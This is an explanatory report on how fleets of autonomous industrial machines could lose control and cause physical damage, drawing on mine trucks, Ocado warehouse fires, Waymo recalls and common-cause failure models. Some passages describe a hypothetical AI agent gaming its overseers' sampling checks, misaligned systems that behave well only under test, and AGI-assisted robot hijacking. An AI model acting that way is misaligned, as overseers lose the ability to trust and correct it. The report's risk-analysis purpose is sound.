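# Loss of control over fleets of autonomous industrial machines: how large physical damage could arise and how it could be limited

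## What is a fleet of autonomous industrial machines, and what does losing control of one mean?

A fleet of autonomous industrial machines is a group of machines that do physical work without a person at the controls of each one, and that share software, a controller or an operator, so that one cause can affect them all. Such fleets are increasingly common in mines, warehouses, ports and power grids, and on farms and roads. The safety question is whether a fault, an attack or an AI system with the wrong aims could make many machines do damage at the same time, and whether anyone could stop them. There is no public record of an autonomous industrial fleet causing mass destruction. The evidence consists of smaller accidents, calculations of what the machines could do, and conjecture, and these differ greatly in reliability.

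### From the wheels to the control room

At Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in Western Australia, 78 haul trucks run without drivers. They are ordinary trucks with automation added later. The equipment maker Epiroc and the mining company Hancock Iron Ore report that the fleet has moved more than 500 million tonnes of material (The Construction Index, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 2026). Such systems have much the same layers everywhere, though details differ between makers.

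The lowest layer is the hardware. Sensors measure the truck's position and surroundings, and motors, brakes and steering control its movement. A truck built for a human driver also needs drive-by-wire, the electronics that let a computer operate the pedals and steering wheel. EACON Mining Technology's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026) describes such a conversion at a gold mine, where six Komatsu trucks now work the day shift with no safety driver aboard.

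Onboard software turns the sensor readings into an estimate of the truck's position and surroundings, and turns an order ("go to this shovel, load, go to that dump") into steering and braking. It should also put the truck into a safe state when something goes wrong. For a haul truck, a safe state usually means parked with the brakes on. For an aircraft it means landed, and for a furnace, cooled down.

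The orders come from the fleet controller, the central software that assigns tasks, routes or settings to the machines. The fleet controller and the software that drives each machine can come from different companies. Komatsu, for example, plans to put TIER IV's driving software on three models of dump truck and link the trucks to EARTHBRAIN's fleet management system, which is to coordinate traffic across the whole site, according to The Construction Index's *Komatsu to develop driverless dump truck systems*.

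Some of the computing may happen further away. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026), a monograph on AI systems that sense and act on the physical world, divides the work among the device itself, "edge" computers close to it, and the cloud. The cloud suits jobs that can tolerate a short delay, such as storing logs, preparing maps and distributing new software. Engineers call the computers and networks that run physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office computing. In plants where a process can burn or explode, the OT often includes a safety instrumented system, separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state whatever the main controller commands.

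At the top of the control hierarchy, a few people watch many machines from a control room, set priorities and close roads for maintenance. Some fleets also have remote assistance, in which people respond to a machine's queries or guide it when its software can't determine what to do.

The layers differ in how much the machines share. Each truck has its own brakes, so a worn brake affects only that truck. Each truck also runs its own copy of the onboard software, but the copies are identical, so a mistake in the software is present in every truck and affects any that meet the conditions that trigger it. There is only one fleet controller (perhaps with a backup running the same code), and a wrong order from it can reach every truck within moments. The trucks also share the radio network, the site map and the control-room staff. A common-cause failure is the failure of many units from one shared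 cause, and most of the shared causes are in the higher layers.

The size of a fleet therefore depends on the layer. Roy Hill's 78 trucks form one fleet because they answer to one operation. Grouping trucks by shared software gives much larger fleets. Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck* reports 1,000 trucks commissioned with Komatsu's haulage system, at mines in North America, South America, Australia and Europe. The same journal's *CAT's 2025 reports highlight AI push, automation growth and slow safety results* reports 827 automated trucks for Caterpillar, and EACON Mining Technology claims more than 2,500. A flaw in the common design could be present at every site that uses it, but no one might be able to send a command to all 1,000 Komatsu trucks, because mines may run separate controllers and different software versions.

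### How many machines there are

The number of autonomous haul trucks is growing fast, almost entirely in China. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) lists 5,684 at surface mines in July 2026, up 48 percent from the 3,832 that GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector* (2025) gave for July 2025. China's count rose from 2,090 to 3,843, while the rest of the world added only 99 trucks. Both totals include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have a driver in the cab, so the number running driverless is lower. The three makers' own figures add up to about 4,300. If the counts are at all comparable (their dates differ, and a maker's running total may include retired trucks), three haulage systems account for roughly three quarters of the world's autonomous haul trucks.

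Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* puts autonomous equipment at only 4.2 percent of the trucks, surface drills and underground loaders operating at mines.

Factory robots are a thousand times more numerous. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) reports that the world's stock of industrial robots reached 5 million in 2025, more than double that of seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China. Most industrial robots are arms that stay in one place, which limits what each one can hit.

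The International Federation of Robotics classes warehouse robots as transport and logistics robots. Its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports that suppliers sold 117,500 robots in this category in 2025, up 21 percent. That figure is one year's sales from a sample of 238 suppliers, not a count of machines in use, so it can't be compared with the 5 million.

Humanoid robots have so far attracted more attention than their numbers warrant. The federation counted about 7,000 full-size ones sold in 2025. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* quotes the federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, as saying that many of these were not doing productive work. Research institutions had bought some, and companies were using others to gather data for training AI models. Carmakers were running pilots with a handful or a few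 dozen per plant. The same article cites a Bank of America forecast of 1.2 million shipments by 2030.

Robotaxis operate commercially in more than 20 cities, according to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of the International Energy Agency's yearly survey of electric cars. They carry passengers and are not industrial machines in the narrow sense. The rest of this report still uses them as evidence, because they have the same layers as a mine's trucks and they fail in public, where passengers, police and other drivers see what happens, not just the operator's staff.

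These figures don't measure how many machines one fault or one command could reach, which matters most for mass damage. If a million robots are divided among ten thousand separate controllers, a fault or command in one controller could reach a hundred robots on average, far fewer machines than in a fleet of a thousand trucks under a single controller.

### Two traditions of "loss of control"

People who study advanced AI and people who design safe machinery both speak of loss of control, and they mean different things by it.

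In AI policy, "loss of control" refers to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can take on many kinds of task. A RAND study mainly about emergency planning, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), uses the term for situations in which human oversight fails to "adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. This definition leaves out much of what could go wrong at a mine. The software that steers a haul truck is not general-purpose, so 78 trucks driving out of control because of a bad map would fall outside the definition unless a general-purpose AI were giving the orders.

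Other definitions in this tradition differ on how permanent the loss of control must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. That condition suits concerns about humanity's future better than it suits heavy machinery, where regaining control after ten minutes can be too late to prevent serious damage.

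Safety engineers have a broader and older idea of losing control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method that industries with dangerous equipment have used for decades. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as keeping a system inside set limits, and accidents as the result when control over those limits fails. In the accompanying procedure, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), an analyst lists the losses to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them, draws the system as a set of control loops, looks for commands that could be unsafe, and asks what might cause each one.

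In a control loop, a controller, human or automatic, gives a command, an actuator carries it out on the process, and a sensor reports back. The controller then chooses the next command using the report and a process model, which is the controller's picture of what the process is doing and how it will respond. At a mine, the process is the trucks on their roads, and a command might be to keep off a certain ramp. The process model includes the map, the last known position of every truck, and the assumption that a truck at a given speed can stop in a given distance.

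Any of these parts can fail. The radio link can drop the command, or a position report can arrive late. But an accident can also happen when every component works. Suppose rain has made the ramp slippery and nobody has changed the stopping distance in the system. The sensors report correctly, the fleet controller spaces the trucks as its designers specified, and the brakes grip the wheels, but the trucks slide into one another because the process model is wrong. Barrett and colleagues stress this possibility because traditional methods of hazard analysis look for broken parts and can miss it.

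A command itself can be unsafe in four ways. With an order to stop, for example, the controller may fail to give it, give it where stopping is dangerous (such as in the path of another truck), give it at the wrong moment, or let it lapse before the danger has passed. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to cause particular trouble with AI, because an AI system can act much faster than the people supervising it.

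People can also cause a loss of control when all the equipment works. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who know they should take a system offline but don't, because the business has come to depend on it. They also describe organisations that relax their precautions after a period without incidents, which may have been luck. If a mine earns nothing while its trucks are stopped, its operators have an obvious reason to delay stopping them.

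Their one worked case is a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read chat messages and flag possible bomb threats. The case involves no machines, and the human staff are the controller. They can change the agent's instructions or software or shut it down, and they check it by reading samples of its decisions. In one scenario, the agent can predict which decisions the staff will sample and behaves well only on those, so the staff overrate it, correct nothing, and miss a threat. In another, which is probably more common, the people under surveillance change their coded language, and messages go unflagged while testing and approvals delay the agency's update.

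Both apply readily to a fleet. An operator who judges thousands of trips by a sample of logs depends on that sample not being misleading, and one who takes a week to approve a correction leaves the fleet exposed in the meantime. But the case is invented, and Barrett and colleagues do not compare their method with others or claim that it finds every hazard. They also cover only the simplest loop, in which a human directly controls a process that contains an AI, and leave out automated AI controllers, interacting AI agents and hostile people. A mine has at least two loops, because the staff oversee a fleet controller that in turn controls the trucks. The paper therefore provides good vocabulary for describing fleets, but no evidence about how often they fail.

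A definition suited to fleets can draw on each tradition. Loss of control is a state in which the people responsible can no longer direct, correct or stop a system in time to prevent harm. This definition applies whether or not the software is general-purpose, and even if control returns an hour later.

People can lose control without anything else gaining it, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them, and concludes that disruption by an AI system can be enough to take it away. It adds that someone can lose control at one level and keep it at another. If all 78 trucks have parked themselves and will not restart, the mine can no longer make them haul ore, but it has kept them from hurting anyone. That result is tolerable for ore trucks, but would be much less so for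 machines that other people's safety depends on, such as those that keep a power grid running.

### Malfunction, takeover and misalignment

A line of trucks driving through a barrier could have three quite different causes, and the way to prevent it depends almost entirely on the cause.

Loss of control may come from a malfunction, such as a software error, a bad map, a failed sensor or a flawed assumption like the one about the wet ramp. Nobody is directing the machines toward harm, but a malfunction can still spread, for example through a cascade, in which each failure causes the next. However, it does not adapt to attempts to stop it, and it tends to recur in the same way, so there is a fair chance of catching it on a few machines before it reaches the rest. Staged updates rely on this by installing new software on a few machines first and on the others only if nothing goes wrong.

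Hostile people may instead take control by getting into the operational technology and issuing their own orders. The trucks might then be in perfect working order and obey every command, but the commands would come from the attackers. Attackers can choose their moment, hide what they are doing and change their approach when it fails. A trial on a few machines offers little protection against attackers willing to wait until it ends.

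The third possibility is a misaligned AI, an AI system that pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. Barrett and colleagues distinguish two causes. Developers may reward the wrong thing in training because the right thing is hard to specify, or training may produce a system with a different goal from the one they rewarded. Either way, the system may behave well in tests and differently afterwards. In the worst case, it does so deliberately, following commands only when they do not interfere with its goal. Such a system could adapt as a human attacker does, and it would not need to break in if the operator had already put it in charge of the fleet.

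The borders between these categories are not always sharp. If criminals use an obedient AI to break into a mine's network, that is a takeover, because the AI is doing what its users want. A scheduling program that packs trucks too closely because someone told it to maximise tonnes per hour is harder to classify. In a sense it pursues the wrong goal, but operators can change its target without resistance, so for practical purposes it is a malfunction. In doubtful cases, the test is whether the system would work around an attempt to correct it.

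Chin and colleagues mention a common grouping of AI risks that includes misuse, misalignment and structural risks. Structural risks come from how a society or an industry is organized. For fleets, they are better seen as background than as a fourth cause alongside malfunctions, intruders and misaligned AI. A mining industry that buys most of its trucks' software from three suppliers, or a control room with too few people, does not by itself make a truck move, but it affects how far any of those three causes could reach.

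## How much damage could such machines do?

The damage from a fleet out of control depends on how many machines the failure reaches, how much harm each of them does per hour, and how many hours pass before someone intervenes effectively. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate:

*damage ≈ number of machines × harm per machine per hour × hours until effective intervention*

Suppose a bad update makes 1,000 warehouse robots each ruin £500 worth of goods an hour. If the staff need ten hours to stop them, the loss is £5 million. Stopping them after one hour would cut it to £500,000, and so would sending the update to only 100 of the robots.

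In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, Scharre (2016) uses "damage potential" for the damage an autonomous system could do, if it failed, before a human operator could correct it. This depends on how long correction takes and on the system's inherent hazard, meaning how bad the consequences are if it does its task wrongly in a given place. A self-driving car, for example, has a higher inherent hazard in a crowded street than on a closed track. Scharre also considers the "aggregate damage potential" of all systems of one type in operation, because a software flaw in one is probably present in the rest. Thousands of people, by contrast, are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way.

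He illustrates the effect of time with two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and chooses its own radar. If both had a flaw that made them mistake friendly objects for enemy ones, the Harpy would be more likely to find something wrong to hit, even if its warhead were no bigger than the missile's. But a Harpy can hit only one thing, while a drone with several missiles could keep firing until it ran out.

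Scharre gives no formula, and simply multiplying the three factors gets some cases wrong. Like a weapon that has run out of ammunition, a truck that has driven into a pit wall does no further harm, however long the control room takes to react, so multiplication overestimates the damage. It underestimates the damage from a fire, because a fire grows and can do many times as much damage in its second hour as in its first. A stricter calculation would add up the harm over time instead of assuming a constant rate, but multiplication still helps show which factor dominates in a given case.

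### The energy of moving machines

When a machine hits something, its kinetic energy limits the damage the impact itself can do. That energy is half the machine's mass times the square of its speed. A loaded haul truck weighing 600 tonnes and travelling at 60 km/h carries about 83 megajoules (MJ). TNT releases about 4.2 MJ per kilogram, so the truck carries as much energy as about 20 kg of TNT. A fleet of 2,500 cars, each weighing 2.5 tonnes and travelling at 50 km/h, carries about 600 MJ, equivalent to about 145 kg of TNT.

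In August 2020 a store of ammonium nitrate exploded at the port of Beirut and killed more than 200 people. *Preliminary yield estimation of the 2020 Beirut explosion using video footage from social media* (Rigby, Lodge and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the blast was equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, with 1,120 tonnes as a reasonable upper limit. *Yield estimation of the 2020 Beirut explosion using open access waveform and remote sensing data* (Pilger, Gaebler and colleagues, 2021) gives a much wider range of 130 to 2,000 tonnes.

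If the explosion was equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, matching its energy would take about 25,000 of the loaded trucks moving at 60 km/h. GlobalData counted 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at the world's surface mines, less than a quarter of that number. Most of them weigh less than 600 tonnes, but even if they all weighed that much and drove at 60 km/h, their combined kinetic energy would equal only 113 tonnes of TNT, which is below the bottom of the wider range.

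The comparison is less helpful for predicting deaths. A crash does not send a blast wave through a city, but a car needs very little energy to kill a pedestrian. Each car in the example carries the equivalent of less than 60 grams of TNT, yet Scharre reports that human drivers kill more than 30,000 people a year in the United States, or about 80 a day. That yearly toll comes from the traffic of a whole country. A fleet could approach it by collisions alone only if it was very large and moved among people, or if nobody managed to stop it for a long time.

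A machine's fuel holds far more energy than its motion. A large haul truck might carry 4,000 litres of diesel, which contain about 140 GJ, some 1,700 times the energy of the truck's motion. Diesel normally burns rather than explodes, so the harm depends on what the fire can reach.

### Poison, water and the loss of services

The worst industrial disasters killed people by means other than collision. Autonomous machines did not cause these disasters, which are cited here only for scale. In December 1984, more than 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports at least 3,800 immediate deaths and many thousands of later ones. The leak was so deadly because the gas was poisonous and escaped next to a city where people were asleep. Neither the quantity of gas nor its energy explains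 the toll, since a single large haul truck can carry several times that weight in ore.

In August 1975 the Banqiao dam in China's Henan province collapsed after a typhoon, along with dozens of smaller dams. About 26,000 people drowned, according to official Chinese figures. Human Rights Watch, in *The Three Gorges Dam in China* (1995), cited estimates of up to 230,000 dead. The figures differ partly because only some include deaths from disease and hunger after the flood.

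One million cubic metres of water falling 20 metres releases about 196 GJ, equal to the kinetic energy of 2,350 of the loaded trucks travelling at 60 km/h. The reservoir at Banqiao held several hundred million cubic metres.

To cause harm on this scale, a fleet would probably have to handle or control something much more dangerous than its own machines, such as fuel, chemicals or the gates of a dam. The number of machines is therefore a poor guide to risk. A controller that runs a few valves at a chemical plant might be able to do more damage than one that directs a thousand trucks in a desert.

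The other route to harm is the loss of a service that people depend on. The harm per hour starts near zero and rises, even while every machine in the fleet is safely parked. A hospital with a backup generator, for example, may get through the first hours of a power cut without harm, then lose patients when the fuel runs out.

### The fires at Andover and Erith

No known loss at an automated site comes near these disasters. Two fires at warehouses of the British online grocer Ocado are among the largest and best documented losses. In these warehouses, robots travel on top of a large grid of stored groceries and pick out customers' orders.

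The warehouse at Andover, in southern England, had two grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. Only robots worked in the grids, so the designers left no access for people. In a conventional warehouse, the aisles for forklift trucks also separate the racks, so a fire has gaps to cross. According to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019), the building had an air-sampling system to detect fires early and sprinklers to control a fire until firefighters arrived.

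At 01:41 on 5 February 2019, an electrical arc started a fire while a robot was charging. Investigators said the fault set light to the robot's plastic lid, according to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. The detection system missed the fire, and an engineer saw it at 02:15. Ocado's engineers tried to put it out themselves instead of calling the fire service. The sprinklers came on at 02:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. Once staff realised it was still burning, they turned the water back on and called for help, an hour after the fire had started.

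Firefighters could not reach the seat of the fire, deep among the densely packed goods. More than 300 were at work at its height, and crews fought it for four days. The building was a total loss. The BBC reported that the authorities evacuated about 100 residents because they feared a three-tonne cylinder of ammonia might explode. Four firefighters were treated for minor smoke inhalation, and no Ocado staff were hurt.

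Ocado Group's *Final Results* (2020) put the cost of the fire at £111.8 million, including the assets destroyed. By then the company had recognised £23.8 million of insurance money against that cost. The following year it recognised another £99.9 million, this time also for rebuilding and lost business. The fire also removed about 10 percent of the company's sales capacity.

The fleet at Andover had hundreds of robots (the fire service gave more than 500 in July 2019 and more than 1,000 in September), but the failure of one was enough to destroy the warehouse. The loss came from the other two factors, the fuel around the robot and the hour that passed before anyone called the fire service.

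It is harder to say whether a quicker response would have saved the building. The fire service called the sprinkler shutdown a significant factor in the system's failure. But its later report, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Presentation* (2019), concluded that the firefighters could not have prevented a total loss, given the factors that had let the fire grow. The two statements are compatible if the building was already beyond saving when the fire service was called. The fire service was, however, judging its own performance.

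The fire at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, began on 16 July 2021 after three robots collided on the grid. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) gives no reason for the collision. About 800 staff left the building before the fire brigade arrived, and no injuries were reported, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). The brigade sent 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters, and had the fire under control more than 13 hours after the call. The fire damaged less than 1 percent of the grid.

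Ocado Group credits its fire attenuation measures with limiting the Erith fire. It had introduced many of them after a safety review in 2019, and after the Andover fire it also removed the plastic lids from the robots and added heat sensors and local smoke detectors. These changes may well have reduced the damage, but two fires are too few to tell by how much. The Erith fire started around midday with hundreds of people in the building, whereas the Andover fire started in the middle of the night. Staff nearby could have reduced the loss at Erith even without the new equipment.

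At Erith, too, the loss of service far exceeded the physical damage. Robots were filling orders again within a week, but temporary safety measures limited the site's capacity, which the company did not expect to restore until the end of November. Ocado Group's *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021) estimates that the disruption cost about 300,000 orders and £35 million in revenue in the first seven weeks. Before it burned down, the Andover warehouse would have taken roughly ten weeks to process that many orders. The company expected operating losses of about £10 million and about £10 million more in write-offs and other costs, with insurance covering about half of the total.

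### What hijacked robots might do

Accidents are weak evidence of how much damage someone could do with machines on purpose. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider attackers who hijack robots with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They sort the possible effects by four levels of harm and three kinds of attacker.

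| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Stalking people and their families; extortion | Single or occasional assaults | A mass-casualty event | None listed |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opposing groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency of humans, AI and robots | General warfare with humans, AI and robots |

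The levels are judgements about kinds of harm, without casualty figures, and "considerable damage" already includes an event with mass casualties. Vermeer and colleagues also assign no probabilities. The table depends on AGI, and they acknowledge that experts disagree about when anyone might build it.

Only intimidation has a real precedent, which was small and did not require AGI. According to ABC News in Australia, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities in 2024, shouted racist abuse through their speakers and made one chase its owner's dog.

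Scharre recounts that in 2015 two hackers revealed flaws that let them take control of the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road, showing that outsiders could take over a machine heavy enough to kill. Nobody is publicly known to have used hijacked robots to assault people, let alone to cause mass casualties or wage war. The Ocado fires are not an example of such an attack, because no one had hijacked the robots.

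The table assumes that attackers have an AGI, which has not happened yet, so the absence of precedents is weak evidence against such attacks. But Vermeer and colleagues' scenario also requires many machines to be within one attacker's reach. They warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. The warning is based on projections for all mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drones, which have many makers and many separate controllers. An attacker could reach millions at once only if a single supplier had a very large share of the market or if the attacker broke into a large number of systems, which AGI might make easier.

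The most destructive scenario in the paper fits the energy comparison above. Robots and vehicles deliver explosives to large fuel stores, and the resulting fires and chemicals do most of the harm. The robots mainly provide transport and coordination, and their own strength and speed contribute little.

### Can anyone put probabilities on it?

For accidents of a familiar kind, insurers have a standard way to do it. They estimate how often such events happen and how much each one costs. In the simplest version, which Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, set out as a starting point, the events arrive at random at a steady average rate, and the size of each loss is a random draw from a fixed distribution. If *N* events happen in a given period, the total loss is

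*X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N*

where each *Z* is the cost of one event. The expected loss is the average number of events times the average cost. Mathematicians call this a compound Poisson process.

The two Ocado warehouse fires are too few to give a reliable average loss. Before insurance, Andover cost about £112 million and Erith about £20 million, an average of £66 million. Without Andover, the average would be £20 million. An insurer would want data on many more fires, and would also need to know how many comparable warehouses had operated without one, and for how long.

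No catastrophe is on record, which limits how high the probability of one can be but does not show that it is zero. If no catastrophe has happened in *n* independent years of operation, the yearly rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. For example, if 1,000 fleets had each run for one year without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be three per thousand fleets per year. An industry with 10,000 such fleets could then expect up to 30 catastrophes a year. This calculation assumes that next year's fleets resemble last year's and that fleets fail independently. Shared software breaks the second assumption, and new AI controllers may break the first.

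Carpenter and colleagues argue that people can't list everything that could go wrong with frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. This is a deeper problem than the one described by the economist Frank Knight, in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Catastrophes involving fleets can be sorted in the same way. A warehouse fire that starts at a charging point belongs to the first group and a mass hijacking by AGI belongs to the second, but by definition nobody can give an example of the third.

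Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate each one's likelihood and cost. The teams would repeat this regularly to cover more events that nobody had previously imagined. American terrorism insurance provides a precedent, since the government requires insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack that it describes in detail, including the street corner and wind speed. Keeping the teams separate matters because people who have just written a vivid scenario may overestimate its likelihood. Carpenter and colleagues expect the method to temper both exaggerated fears and complacency, but they accept that it can't remove the underlying uncertainty.

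For fleets, the method would probably work better for estimating damage than for estimating likelihood. An underwriter with the plan of a warehouse can estimate what a fire would destroy in an hour and check the estimate against fires in similar buildings. An estimate of how often a hostile state will take over ten thousand delivery robots can't be checked in this way. Scharre argues that even the rate of ordinary accidents is often impossible to calculate in advance in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. He says accidents in such systems are bound to happen eventually because faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw.

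## Why would many machines fail at the same time?

Machines that fail independently almost never fail in large numbers on the same day. A mine with 78 trucks will often have one in the workshop, but half of them will stop in one afternoon only if something they share goes wrong. Engineers have had a simple way to calculate the effect of shared causes since the 1970s, when Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model for the backup equipment of nuclear reactors. The safety of a reactor with three emergency pumps depends less on how often one pump fails than on how often all three fail for the same reason.

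### The beta factor

The model divides each machine's failures into those that affect only that machine, such as a worn bearing, and those from a cause common to all the machines. The common share is β (beta). If *Q* is the probability that a given machine fails on a given day, then

*Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ*

The first term is the machine's own failures. The second is the probability that the whole fleet fails together.

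Suppose a fleet has 1,000 machines, and each has a probability of 0.001 of failing on any day. If β is zero, one machine fails a day on average, and ten or more fail on the same day about once in 25,000 years. A day with 100 or more failures would effectively never happen, because its probability has about 160 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

If β is 1 percent, the whole fleet fails with a probability of 0.00001 a day, or once in about 274 years. Among 100 such fleets, one would fail completely every 2.7 years on average. If β is 10 percent, a single fleet fails once in 27 years, and one of the 100 fails about every 100 days.

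The average failure rate hardly shows the risk of a common failure. With β at 1 percent, the fleet still loses one machine a day, because a thousand failures once in 274 years add only 0.01 to the daily figure. An operator who watches breakdown statistics would have a 96 percent chance of seeing no common failure in ten years, and might conclude that there was no common cause to worry about. Comparisons with human drivers have the same weakness. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, claims that its cars greatly reduce injury-causing crashes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That may well be true, but an average over separate crashes doesn't measure how likely the cars are to fail together.

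Published values of β are mostly between 0.5 and 10 percent. The international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, gives 0.5 to 5 percent for the logic units that make decisions and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and devices such as valves. Nuclear risk studies have often assumed 10 percent where they lacked better data. All these values describe small groups of hardware, typically two to four units, so applying them to a thousand machines is a large extrapolation.

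The model fits identical software even less well, because two copies given the same input will normally make the same mistake. For a given flaw, β is close to 100 percent if every machine meets the triggering condition at the same moment, and close to zero if they meet it one at a time. IEC 61508 uses β only for random hardware failures and deals with software errors through rules on how developers write and test programs. Each new release also changes the flaws, so past failures may come from a program that no longer runs anywhere.

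Another limitation of the model is that a common cause stops every machine. A later variant, the binomial failure rate model, is more realistic because each machine has a probability *p* of failing when a random shock hits the group. If a shock reaches 1,000 machines and *p* is 0.1, about 100 fail. For software, the number that fail together depends on how many have the flaw and how many of those encounter the conditions that trigger it at about the same time.

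### A flaw in every copy

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they could drive at speed into freeway roadworks. In its filing with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Far fewer had actually done so. The filing lists one event in Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given priority to avoiding other hazards.

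All 3,871 cars had the flaw, but only certain sets of cones triggered it. The incidents occurred in clusters, probably because cars with the same software processed the same scene in the same way.

Replacing the software doesn't always remove a flaw. Waymo's recall of 3,791 cars in May 2026 covered both the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Cars of either generation might slow down but not stop for deep floodwater on faster roads.

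Separate teams tend to make some of the same mistakes. In the experiment reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program to the same specification, then tested all the programs on a million cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than chance would explain, because some inputs were hard and several programmers got them wrong. Buying trucks from two suppliers therefore reduces the share of faults that the trucks have in common but doesn't bring it to zero.

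### An update that brings the fault with it

A single software release can give a whole fleet the same flaw, even if the software has worked for years. Waymo's cars had a long-standing feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car could now conclude that it was blocking a school bus that had stopped to let children on or off, and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 3,067 affected cars, all with the defect. No collisions resulted. The problem arose only when the old feature was combined with the new prediction method, so testing either one alone could have missed it.

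Unlike the school-bus flaw, which needed a bus to trigger it, an update sent out by the American security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 crashed computers without any outside event. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows to detect intruders, and it receives frequent small files describing new threats. One of these files made the program look for a twenty-first item in a list of twenty. Reading past the end of the list crashed the computer, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

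Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1 percent of the total, but the failures grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and broadcasters around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Customers could delay new versions of the main program but not the small files, which reached everyone at once. Because the fault appeared immediately, releasing the update in stages would probably have revealed it on the first few machines.

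None of those computers controlled a truck, and most of the harm came from lost services. If the same mechanism had crashed the computers in a fleet of vehicles, the harm would have depended on how many were moving and whether each moving vehicle had something outside the crashed computer that could apply the brakes.

### Losing the cloud together

A fleet can also stop when nothing is wrong with the machines. If they all rely on a distant data centre for orders, maps or permission to start, a failure there affects them all. CNBC reported that a fault in Amazon's cloud service in December 2021 halted work in some of the company's own warehouses and left delivery drivers without routes.

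The severity of such a loss depends on the onboard software. A machine might finish its task from stored instructions, stop at once, or carry on with orders that are no longer right. Designers usually prefer the machine to stop, but when all the machines follow the same stopping rules, losing one service stops the whole fleet. Large numbers of robotaxis have stopped in Wuhan and, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, during a power cut in San Francisco.

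### Protection settings that agree too well

Some of the best-documented common-cause failures come from the power grid, where equipment disconnects itself to avoid damage. One solar plant disconnecting causes no trouble, but if hundreds of machines are set to disconnect at the same threshold, one disturbance can take them all offline within a fraction of a second.

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused a series of short circuits on high-voltage lines. After one of them, the grid lost nearly 1,200 MW of solar power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid, found in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) that the plants' inverters had stopped by themselves. Inverters turn a solar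 panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current. The short circuit had not cut off any of the solar plants, and the line's protection had cleared it in about 40 milliseconds.

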